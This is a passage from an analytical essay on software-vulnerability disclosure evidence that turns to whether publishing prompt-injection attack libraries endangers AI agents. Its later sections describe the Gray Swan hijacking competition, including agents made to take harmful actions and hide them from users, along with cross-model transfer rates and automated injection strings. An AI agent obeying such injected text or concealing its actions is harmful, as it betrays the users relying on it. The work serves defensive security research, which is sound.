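Finders also choose how to disclose, and some go public because a vendor has ignored them. Flaws in neglected software may be easier to attack whatever the finder does. An intrusion detection system raises alerts only for attacks that match its signatures, so if full disclosure brings signatures sooner, some attacks that appear to come earlier may only have been detected earlier.

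Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many other flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target periods when security staff are overstretched. They also warn that poorer and less sophisticated users may bear more of the harm. A firm with its own security team can respond to a public warning the same day, while a small business may not see it for weeks. Disclosure could therefore change who is attacked without changing the total number of attacks.

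### Zero-day flaws after they became public

Some attackers exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it, and these attacks are hard to count because nobody yet knows what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, described a solution they had first presented in 2012. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched for those files in records of everything that users of 11 million Windows computers had downloaded since February 2008. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, attackers had already been using that flaw.

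They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks before disclosure lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. Of the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days.

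The 100,000-fold increase is the upper end of a wide range, and it counts different malicious files, not victims. Criminals often repackage one exploit in many files to evade antivirus software, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase. They also had no comparison group. Attackers who had spent months testing an exploit might have been about to use it more widely anyway, and in some cases a rise in attacks may have led someone to discover and disclose the flaw.

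The study gives some support to Rescorla's assumption that secret exploitation usually does less damage than public exploitation. A few attackers used most of the 18 flaws against a few targets, and mass attacks followed only after disclosure. One exception was the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines in the study over more than two months before anyone detected it. Secrecy also did not protect the people attackers had already targeted, who went without a patch for most of a year on average. The study's method missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including many used in targeted attacks, so it probably understates the harm done in secret.

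### Exploit code before and after the patch

The most direct evidence on exploit code is in the seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, published in 2021 by the research firm Cyentia Institute. It analyses 59,695 flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020, using records of how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed them and attack data from several sources, including the security company Fortinet.

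Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without. But nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

Cyentia found that when exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation occurred an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first, with a median of 90 days. The average in the previous volume was 47 days. Cyentia advises against giving either number much weight, because the two curves keep moving apart and a longer study will produce a larger gap.

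Cyentia then tested two explanations that would have been good news for defenders. Flaws took 63 days on average to fix when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did, so early exploit code did not alarm people into fixing them faster. Cyentia also tested whether attacks only appeared to start earlier because published code helped security companies detect them sooner. For 17% of the exploited flaws, a sensor detected an attack on the first day it had a signature, which suggests that some attacks had been going on unseen. But those first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation, and signatures took longer to appear when the exploit came before the patch. Cyentia suspects that an early release disrupts how vendors and security companies prepare together.

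The slower signatures are some evidence against McKee's argument that published code helps security companies write detection rules, though the data predate the AI tools he has in mind. They do not refute his argument, because a late signature may still arrive sooner than it would have without the code.

Cyentia concluded that it had ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but some of those days may reflect late patches. Its exploitation timeline starts on the day of the patch, and exploit code may come before the patch because the vendor was slow. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January. In both cases, someone releases exploit code on 1 February and attacks begin on 1 March. One vendor issues a patch on 1 January and the other on 1 April. Measured from the patch, attacks on the second flaw start 90 days earlier, even though attacks on both flaws began on the same date.

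The remediation figures have the opposite problem. Remediation time starts when the flaw becomes public, so it includes any wait for a patch. If patches generally came later in the exploit-first group, users in that group may have installed them faster once they could, and a difference of only ten days in the total would hide that.

### Whether exploit writers choose the flaws attackers want

Cyentia found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. It concluded from this that releasing exploit code, at least before a patch, helps attackers more than defenders.

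People who write exploits prefer flaws in popular software that an attacker can reach over the internet and use to take full control, and criminals want the same flaws. Flaws with public exploit code could therefore attract far more attacks than other flaws even if nobody ever used the code.

There is direct evidence that people who publish exploits are selective. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that public exploit code exists for 4.07% of low-severity flaws, 9.39% of medium ones, 11.27% of high ones and 13.94% of critical ones. But severity alone probably can't explain the fifteenfold difference in Cyentia's comparison, because Cyentia found that severity scores made little difference to how exploitation unfolded. The popularity of the software could explain more of it, and Cyentia did not adjust for that.

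The paper repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Many other flaws are so easy to exploit that attackers need no exploit code, and including them might have blurred the result. Without them, the difference grew to nearly 30 times. That fits the view that exploit code matters most where exploits are hard to write. It also fits selection, because exploit writers would most like to be first to demonstrate a remotely exploitable flaw in widely used software.

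Attacks may also lead to the publication of exploit code, because researchers sometimes capture an attack, work out how it operates and publish a demonstration. The fifteenfold comparison groups flaws by whether public code exists and doesn't require the code to predate the attacks. Detection could also inflate the figure, since security companies can more easily write a signature when they have working code to test it against, and their sensors miss attacks they can't recognise.

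Cyentia compared vendors by the share of their flaws that had exploit code and the share that attackers exploited, and described the relationship as fairly loose. Attackers exploited Adobe's flaws far more often than any other vendor's, although Drupal and Apple had the largest shares of flaws with public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, likewise treats public code and exploitation as only loosely linked.

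Kenna Security commissioned the Cyentia study and supplied much of the data. The company sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if people believe that a few flaws are very dangerous and that exploit code helps identify them. It does not obviously benefit from persuading researchers to publish less. The more practical problem is that the remediation figures come from Kenna's customers, who pay for help with patching and may patch faster than most organisations.

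The honeypot regression accounts for selection better than Cyentia's comparison because it compares each flaw with itself, but it is small, old and mainly about announcements. Publishing exploit code probably makes attacks earlier and more widespread. The increase it causes is likely well below fifteenfold, but none of these studies can quantify it.

### A database that counted exploit code as attacks

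All such research depends on knowing when attackers first exploited a flaw. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), who work at Luxembourg's national computer incident centre, tried to find that date for thousands of flaws using public, machine-readable records. Their system links each date to the record it came from.

Their first run, in October 2026, found 5,620 flaws with a date of exploitation. They traced 2,225 of those dates (40%) to Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. A program that collected entries from the archive had labelled each one as a sighting of exploitation, because the labelling scheme then had no category for a proof of concept. Each of these dates was the day someone published code, and the records contained no evidence of an attack.

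Correcting the labels reduced the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. For flaws patched after exploitation, the median delay between the two fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

This kind of error can create the effect that researchers are looking for. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 of which have public exploit code, and attackers exploit 5% of each group, so public code makes no difference. Now suppose a database records every release of code as an attack. All 100 flaws with code will appear to have been exploited, compared with 45 of the other 900, and a researcher will conclude that publishing code makes exploitation 20 times as likely. The timing will also seem to support that conclusion, because every false attack will be dated to the day the code was published.

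Cyentia's sources can't have counted public exploit code as exploitation on a large scale, because only a fifth of the flaws with public code appeared as exploited. The honeypot and intrusion-alert studies avoid this error because they counted network traffic. The risk is greater for claims based on lists of "known exploited" flaws, whose compilers combine many sources and may not say what each date means.

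Exploitation dates can be unreliable even when the labels are correct. After the corrections, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of these, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Only 875 were first-hand observations by a honeypot or similar sensor. Catalogues also add old flaws in batches. CISA's list had 287 entries on its first day in November 2021, and a researcher who took that date literally would wrongly infer a huge wave of attacks that day. Another catalogue had filled in 375 missing dates with the exact time the flaw became public. Treating those as real dates raised the number of flaws counted as exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

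Estimates of how quickly exploit code appears vary just as widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the first public exploit they could date came a median of 610 days after disclosure. They also cite a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues that found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. The two studies covered different flaws and used different archives, and an exploit posted on a personal page may never enter either archive. A figure for how many days attackers or exploit writers take therefore means little unless the reader knows which events were dated.

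### How much time withholding buys

React2Shell, the flaw in McKee's example, let an attacker run code without logging in on servers that used React Server Components, as many websites do. Lachlan Davidson reported it to Meta on 29 November. On 3 December, Meta and Vercel, the company behind a popular framework that uses React, announced the flaw and released patches. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) withheld the exploit code and technical details to give people time to install the patches.

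Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that scanning and exploitation attempts began within hours of the announcement, some of them from infrastructure associated with Asian threat groups. Attackers had been active for more than a day by the time a genuine public exploit was circulating, about 30 hours after the announcement. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that this exploit, which was not Davidson's, worked. Davidson released his own exploits several hours after it appeared.

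JPCERT/CC, Japan's national response team, later reconstructed the attacks on one server in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026). The first sign of a break-in was a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, which appeared about nine hours after Rapid7's confirmation. Over the next two days, several groups of attackers installed more miners and several backdoors. The logs also contained suspicious requests from over 100 addresses. The owner learned of the break-in only when a user reported that someone had defaced the site with a message in four languages urging the owner to patch.

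| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Meta and Vercel announce the flaw and release patches |
| Within hours | Cloudflare sees scanning and attempted exploitation |
| 4 December, 03:25 | Davidson warns that fake exploits are spreading |
| 4 December, 21:30 | Rapid7 confirms a working public exploit |
| 5 December, 06:52 | An attacker installs a miner on the server that JPCERT/CC examined |
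| 5 December, 15:00 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws |
| 7 December, 13:15 | The server's owner learns of the break-in |

The order of events is consistent with attackers using the public exploit, but does not prove that they did. The server's logs did not record the requests' content, so nobody can tell which code the intruders used. Cloudflare's early sightings also don't prove that attackers had a working exploit on the first day, because some may have been trying the fake exploits. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) points out that most early accounts came from companies describing their own private data, which outsiders can't check.

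Withholding the code also made it harder for defenders to tell whether their sites were vulnerable. The fake exploits worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. Davidson worried that people would test their sites with one, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the sites were safe. Scanners also flagged some sites that hosting companies had already protected. Davidson could not yet share a conclusive test, so he could only advise owners to patch if in doubt.

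The four days before the announcement were probably more useful to defenders than the 30 hours after it. Meta and Vercel used those days to prepare patches and warn hosting and firewall companies. Some of those companies had protections running when the flaw was announced, so their customers had some defence before they heard about it.

In open source software, the fix is often public before the announcement. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, a developer had written the fix before the flaw's CVE record came out. The median gap was 18 days and the mean 147, so a minority of fixes were available for far longer. During that time, anyone watching the project could study the changed lines, while most users had no reason to think the update was urgent. A finder who withholds exploit code until the announcement may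 be keeping it from users while skilled attackers already have enough information to write their own.

The figures probably overstate how long attackers have. The 26,803 flaws are about 7% of all CVE records, and in closed software outsiders cannot watch fixes being written. Each change is dated when its author made it, which may be before it became public. Some flaws become known through a mailing list or a vendor's notice before their CVE record appears. However, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe one flaw whose fix was in the source code but not in any release, so attackers could read it before users could install it.

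Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before there is a fix they could learn from. Two analysts at Google's Mandiant, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, counted 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, of which 97 were zero-days. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* reports another possible sign that attackers know about flaws before they become public. The company, which runs sensors across the internet, recorded 104 surges in probing of network equipment over 103 days. In 68 cases, a flaw in the same vendor's products became public afterwards, a median of 11 days later. GreyNoise says that statistical tests ruled out coincidence. But it matched surges to vendors rather than to particular flaws, and large vendors announce flaws so often that an announcement is likely to follow any surge.

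Even when withholding an exploit keeps it from attackers, it protects only people who act before the exploit comes out. In Cyentia's data, organisations took 97 days to fix half of the affected installations when the patch came before the exploit. If they fixed the same share of the remaining installations each day, they would fix about 1% in 30 hours and 19% in 30 days. Owners of vulnerable React sites no doubt moved faster, given the publicity. For ordinary flaws, a delay of a day or two helps very few users unless a hosting company or vendor can protect them all at once.

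## How disclosure changed the behaviour of software vendors and bug finders

Disclosure may affect vendors, who write patches, differently from users, who install them. In 2010, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested their model of vendors' choices on real patches. They used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus, covering 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003. Many of these flaws affected several vendors' products, so the data contained 1,429 pairs of a flaw and a vendor that needed to fix it.

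### How much sooner patches came

They analysed these pairs with a hazard model, which estimates how likely a vendor that has not yet released a patch is to release one on a given day. The model can include the days that passed without a patch even for vendors that still had none when the study ended. A simple average of patching times would have to leave out these vendors, which are the slowest.

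Vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was disclosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is secret and a 5% chance once it is public. The patch will take 50 days on average if the flaw stays secret and 20 if it is published immediately. In the real data, instant disclosure brought patches forward by an estimated 35 days on average.

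Vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open source vendors patched faster than closed source ones. Vendors also patched flaws sooner when CERT disclosed them than when someone else did. CERT may have been better at reaching vendors and getting their attention, but it may also have handled the flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway.

Disclosure dates were not assigned at random, so the main estimate could be too high or too low. In coordinated disclosure, the finder often waits until the vendor is ready, so a patch can coincide with the announcement without being caused by it. But the threat of disclosure can make a vendor hurry before anything is public, and comparing the days before and after disclosure misses that effect. A second public dataset gave consistent results, although finders chose their dates there too.

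These results are compatible with Cyentia's finding that organisations did not fix flaws faster when exploit code came out before the patch, because Cyentia timed the users who install patches, while Arora and colleagues timed the vendors that write them. A vendor can move a few programmers onto a problem when its reputation is at stake, whereas a user may have hundreds of machines and a fixed maintenance schedule, and may not know that exploit code exists. The two studies also measured responses to different events. CERT's notices described a flaw without exploit code, so vendors can evidently respond to publicity alone. The 2010 study does not show whether exploit code would have made them hurry more.

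### Vendors that ignored private reports

In *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen examined what happened when bug finders wrote to vendors privately. They searched the 36,191 exploits in Exploit-DB in October 2016 for mentions of contact or disclosure, and read the 4,867 that matched. Many finders had included a dated log of their emails and the replies.

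When vendors replied, disclosure usually went well. The median time to a first reply was one day. Finders typically waited about a month after contacting the vendor before publishing, and usually agreed to wait longer if the vendor asked. Few published before a patch was ready. These figures mostly describe the successful cases, because vendors that never replied have no reply time to measure.

Many vendors neither replied nor released a patch, even after months of reminders. Some who replied said they no longer supported the product, or that the supposed flaw was intentional. One confirmed the flaws but said it had no time to fix them. Others released patches that did not work.

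Finders often sent vendors exploit code privately, so a lack of proof probably doesn't explain most of the vendors' silence. Publication gave finders an audience that was harder for vendors to ignore. When vendors asked finders to remove exploit code or other details from what they published, none agreed. One finder argued that users needed the code to assess their risk and test workarounds.

Everyone in the sample eventually published exploit code, so the study can't show how often private reporting alone succeeded. It also can't show how many silent vendors released a patch after publication. It does show that some finders, after bad experiences with certain vendors, stopped warning them and published immediately.

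### What disclosure costs a vendor

Publicity should matter more to vendors if it costs them money. In 2007, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal measured how vendors' share prices moved when newspapers or sources such as CERT reported a flaw. They compared each movement with what they would have expected from the wider market that day. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average. Losses were larger when the flaw was severe, when no patch was ready, and when the vendor was small or in a competitive market.

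A vendor can therefore limit its losses by having a patch ready on the day of disclosure, which gives it a reason to use any advance warning. The average loss of 0.6% of a vendor's value is probably out of date, because Telang and Wattal studied a period when a flaw in a major product could make national news. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Microsoft disclosed an average of 592 flaws a month between June and September 2026, and Microsoft can't have lost 0.6% of its value on each one. A single flaw may still hurt a vendor if it is unusually serious or if attackers have already used it.

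### Paying finders to report privately

Payment can also influence bug finders. By the mid-2000s, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative were buying information about software flaws from independent researchers. They passed it to the vendor and could protect their own customers before the flaws became public.

Karthik Kannan and Telang had warned in 2005 that such brokers could make everyone worse off. A broker sells protection, which is worth more when other people are in danger, so it has a reason to let information leak. It can also leak a flaw by accident, because attackers may be able to work out the flaw by taking apart the detection signature that protects the broker's customers.

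Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, tested whether this happened, using 2.4 billion intrusion alerts from 2006 and 2007. Attackers were just as likely to exploit flaws handled by the two brokers as flaws disclosed in other ways. But they were less likely to do so in the first week after disclosure, and the brokers' flaws generated fewer alerts in total. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, reported the same pattern. In their 2012 journal version, they also found a lower risk of exploitation. The evidence that private purchase delays and reduces attacks is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it stops attackers from using a flaw at all.

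If the two groups of flaws were otherwise alike, any leaks were evidently too small to cancel out the benefits of selling flaws privately. But the groups may have differed, because brokers choose what to buy. Some of the finders that Ruohonen and colleagues studied had approached a vendor themselves only after a broker refused to handle or pay for the flaw. The comparison group also included both flaws that CERT had coordinated privately and flaws that people had posted straight to a mailing list. The study therefore compares two particular brokers with everyone else, rather than private reporting with full disclosure.

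### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let a group of large American organisations use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open source software. The model, which nobody outside the programme could use, could find software flaws and write working exploits with little human help. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chip designer NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations at launch, which it did not name, and to about 150 more on 2 June.

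Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from all its models. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used this rule as a natural experiment, comparing changes at the twelve partners and IBM with changes at 267 Chinese firms over the same months. If some outside event had made everyone disclose more flaws, both groups should have changed in the same proportion. Adding Russian firms did not change the result, but there were only nine, with ten flaws in total.

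The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. The firms do not appear to have been clearing a backlog, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited over three months did not change.

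The size of the increase depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Months covered | Increase in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| Only the 27 larger Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 63% |
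| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | October 2024 to September 2025 | None |

Chinese firms also had no access to Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available Anthropic model released in February 2026, so part of the 120% may reflect access to any good Anthropic model. The large firms outside China could use Opus 4.6, so comparing against them is a better test of what Mythos Preview added to public tools. But that comparison gives only borderline evidence. It also stops in May, because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June, and so misses the months when Glasswing disclosures were highest. Disclosures also rose sharply at some firms that were not named partners. Oracle, for example, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 from June onwards, and it is not publicly known whether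 it had access to Mythos Preview by then.

The Chinese firms differ in other ways. Five companies, mostly makers of routers and other hardware, account for about two-thirds of their flaws. Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricted what researchers may share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules around the launch, and Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws afterwards.

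### Whether vendors could keep up

Finding more flaws helps only if someone fixes them. The Zero Day Initiative records when it reports a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix, so Mosk could measure how quickly vendors acted on reports that did not come from their own use of the model. The Glasswing firms did not become slower relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that maintain versions of Linux also kept up, releasing fixes a median of one day after a flaw was published.

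However, these measures include only flaws that someone has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, and that most were still undisclosed. The partners' extra disclosures came to only about 470 a month. Vendors may have fixed the flaws they got to as quickly as ever while thousands more waited. Mosk's data also end when a fix is available, so they don't show whether users installed it.

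### Where outside researchers went

Outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and those who searched the Glasswing firms' code for bounties had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history would have. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

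These researchers therefore seem to have moved to software that the model had not yet searched. But among the 981 who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the decline was only about one flaw per person every two years, and some of it may continue a trend that began in 2025.

The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before it got access to Mythos Preview and 32 afterwards, while reports from outsiders roughly tripled. Most of the extra outside reports came from people who had no credits for finding flaws in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have used public AI models, in which case Mythos Preview was only one of the tools changing the market.

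### Whether attackers used the extra disclosures

Attackers could not use Mythos Preview, but they could read everything the Glasswing firms published. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of flaws exploited did not measurably change.

The two results are compatible because the exploited share of disclosed flaws can fall even if attacks do not. If firms disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six, the share is 1.5%. If the firms then disclose 900 and attackers still exploit six, it drops to 0.7%. Most of the decline came from zero-days, which vendors often learn about because someone has detected an attack. A model that scans code finds flaws whether or not anyone is attacking them, so adding many such flaws lowers the zero-day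 share almost automatically. Mosk therefore does not claim that the programme prevented attacks. The number of zero-days also stayed at about four a month.

The number of exploited flaws matters more than the share when judging whether disclosure helps attackers, but the estimates are imprecise. Mosk had to use the 26 large firms outside China for this comparison, which limits it to flaws published by the end of May. Given the standard errors, the change in the number exploited within three months could be anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 40%. The number exploited within one month could be anywhere from about half the old number to 2.6 times as many, so a moderate rise in attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

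The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China, roughly in line with disclosures. A standard scoring system also rated the new flaws as no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones. Yet the catalogues show no clear rise in exploitation. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws from a long list. If so, one more exploit adds little when they already have more good ones than they can use. This would weaken the link between exploit code and attacks that Cyentia described, though two months of imprecise counts are too little evidence to refute it.

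### Giving attack libraries to defenders first

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a large trial of giving defenders a dangerous capability first. Its results suggest that well-resourced firms can use a head start to make many more fixes within months. They do not show that restricting access was better than a public release, because the study compared only firms that had the model with firms that did not. A public release would have given the model to attackers, but also to the excluded vendors and researchers, and no group in the study worked under those conditions.

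A library of attacks is also less useful to its recipients than a tool for finding flaws. Mythos Preview could search each firm's own code and keep finding new flaws. A library contains attacks that someone has already found, often on models or agents that differ from the recipient's. If the attacks don't work on the recipient's system, the recipient gains little from the head start except knowledge of technique.

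The benefit also depends on whether the recipients can fix the flaws they learn about. The Glasswing firms could patch their own software, but an AI developer may have only partial defences against prompt injection. Its list of unfixed attacks could therefore grow, as the firms' list of undisclosed flaws did.

Sharing attacks privately with vendors, with no publication date, would remove the pressure that disclosure puts on them. The unresponsive vendors in Exploit-DB had also received private warnings, and many did not act on them. A researcher who shares an attack library with AI developers can keep some of that pressure by telling them when the results will become public. The 2010 study supports setting such a date, but not necessarily publishing the attack strings then, since vendors also responded to notices without exploit code.

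Small companies that build agents on other people's models would probably be left out of the group given early access. Firms outside Project Glasswing were in a similar position in April 2026, but they could at least install its members' patches. A company whose agent has too much access to its email or payments may have to make changes to the agent on its own.

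## Tests of whether attacks on one AI agent work on others, and for how long

A published attack library endangers those small companies only if its attacks work on the agents they run, so an attack that works only on a retired model harms nobody. An attack that works on most current models exposes all of their users, including users of agents that its author never tried. In the attacker model, n is the share of agents on which an attack works. Researchers estimate n by running attacks that succeeded on one model against other models.

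The risk from an attack library also depends on how long its attacks keep working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two libraries each work on 20% of agents at release, but one loses half of its working attacks every month and the other loses half every year. Over its lifetime, the second exposes agents to twelve times as much risk as the first.

### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, with help from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

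The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or controlling a house. In 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The participant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In one scenario, the user wanted a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The participant had to make it post a one-star review and tell the user that all had gone as planned.

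An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the agent's final answer.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate on every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of working attacks.

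The rates are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. But each attack got only one turn, so the contest did not measure what a longer exchange could achieve.

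Effort was also uneven, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity and people could choose which models and scenarios to attack. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates, because most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160), and those that faced more were not clearly easier to break.

### Which attacks worked on other models

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran each attack once in its original scenario on all 13 models and two others. Four of the models cannot read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not involve a screen.

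| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but those that succeeded against a weak model rarely worked on the most resistant models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness.

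The attacks on Opus 4.5 may have worked well on other models for two other reasons. Participants had beaten Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the main scenarios, and those may have been the easiest scenarios for every model. Participants could also reuse successful attacks, so some of the attacks credited to Opus 4.5 may have first worked on another model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then been refined until they beat Opus 4.5. The 44–81% range therefore probably overstates how well an attack developed on Opus 4.5 alone would transfer. Reuse cannot explain why the Qwen attacks failed on Opus 4.5, since it would have made them more likely to work there.

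Across the whole set, the attack success rate ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These figures include attacks repeated on the model they had already succeeded against. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had already worked on it. Attacks that had previously worked only on another model succeeded against Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time.

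Some attacks also worked in many scenarios with only a few words changed. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of those scenarios and models, so the attack may not work on every model in every scenario. The next most versatile group succeeded in eight scenarios. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants discovered reusable attacks of this kind. Publishing such an attack could have a similar effect.

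Blocking even the most successful technique would not have helped much, however, because attackers could have switched to another that worked almost as well. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 techniques, and 24 of these had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%.

Attacks that a program writes may transfer less well than those written by people. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes strings that a program optimised against Qwen3-4B, a small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The strings succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A different method, which used GPT-5's own responses to improve each attack, succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time. With four separate tries, it worked at least once in up to 30% of test cases. Practising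 on a resistant model may therefore help an attacker more than a library of strings optimised on another model.

All these tests changed the model and kept the rest of the agent the same. When Nguyen and colleagues did the reverse with INFUSE, most of their attacks stopped working. Someone attacking a real company would usually face both changes at once.

### One hundred attacks on an open-weight model

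Suppose a researcher publishes 100 randomly chosen attacks from the 276 that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An attacker then tries them on an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model.

The published transfer rate is 1%, so about one of the 100 should work. Because the rate is rounded to a whole percentage, the number of working attacks among the 276 must be two, three or four. If it is three, the chance that all three are left out of the 100 is

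(176 × 175 × 174) ÷ (276 × 275 × 274) ≈ 0.26

An attacker who can try all 100 attacks in the library would therefore have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that works on Sonnet 4.5. The chance would be 59% if two of the 276 attacks work, and 84% if four do.

The number of attacks that work depends heavily on the target model. Against Opus 4.5, the expected number is close to zero, since at most one of the 276 can have worked. Against the more vulnerable models, between 25 and 64 of the 100 would work.

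In the competition, 1.0% of all attempts on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, about the same as the rate for the Qwen attacks. Against Sonnet 4.5, the library would therefore give an attacker roughly the same chance per attempt as writing new attacks, though it would save the work of writing them. Ordinary attempts on the weaker models succeeded at most 8.5% of the time, so the library would at least triple an attacker's chance of success. A library of attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 would be far more dangerous, because at least 44% of them would work on each of the other models.

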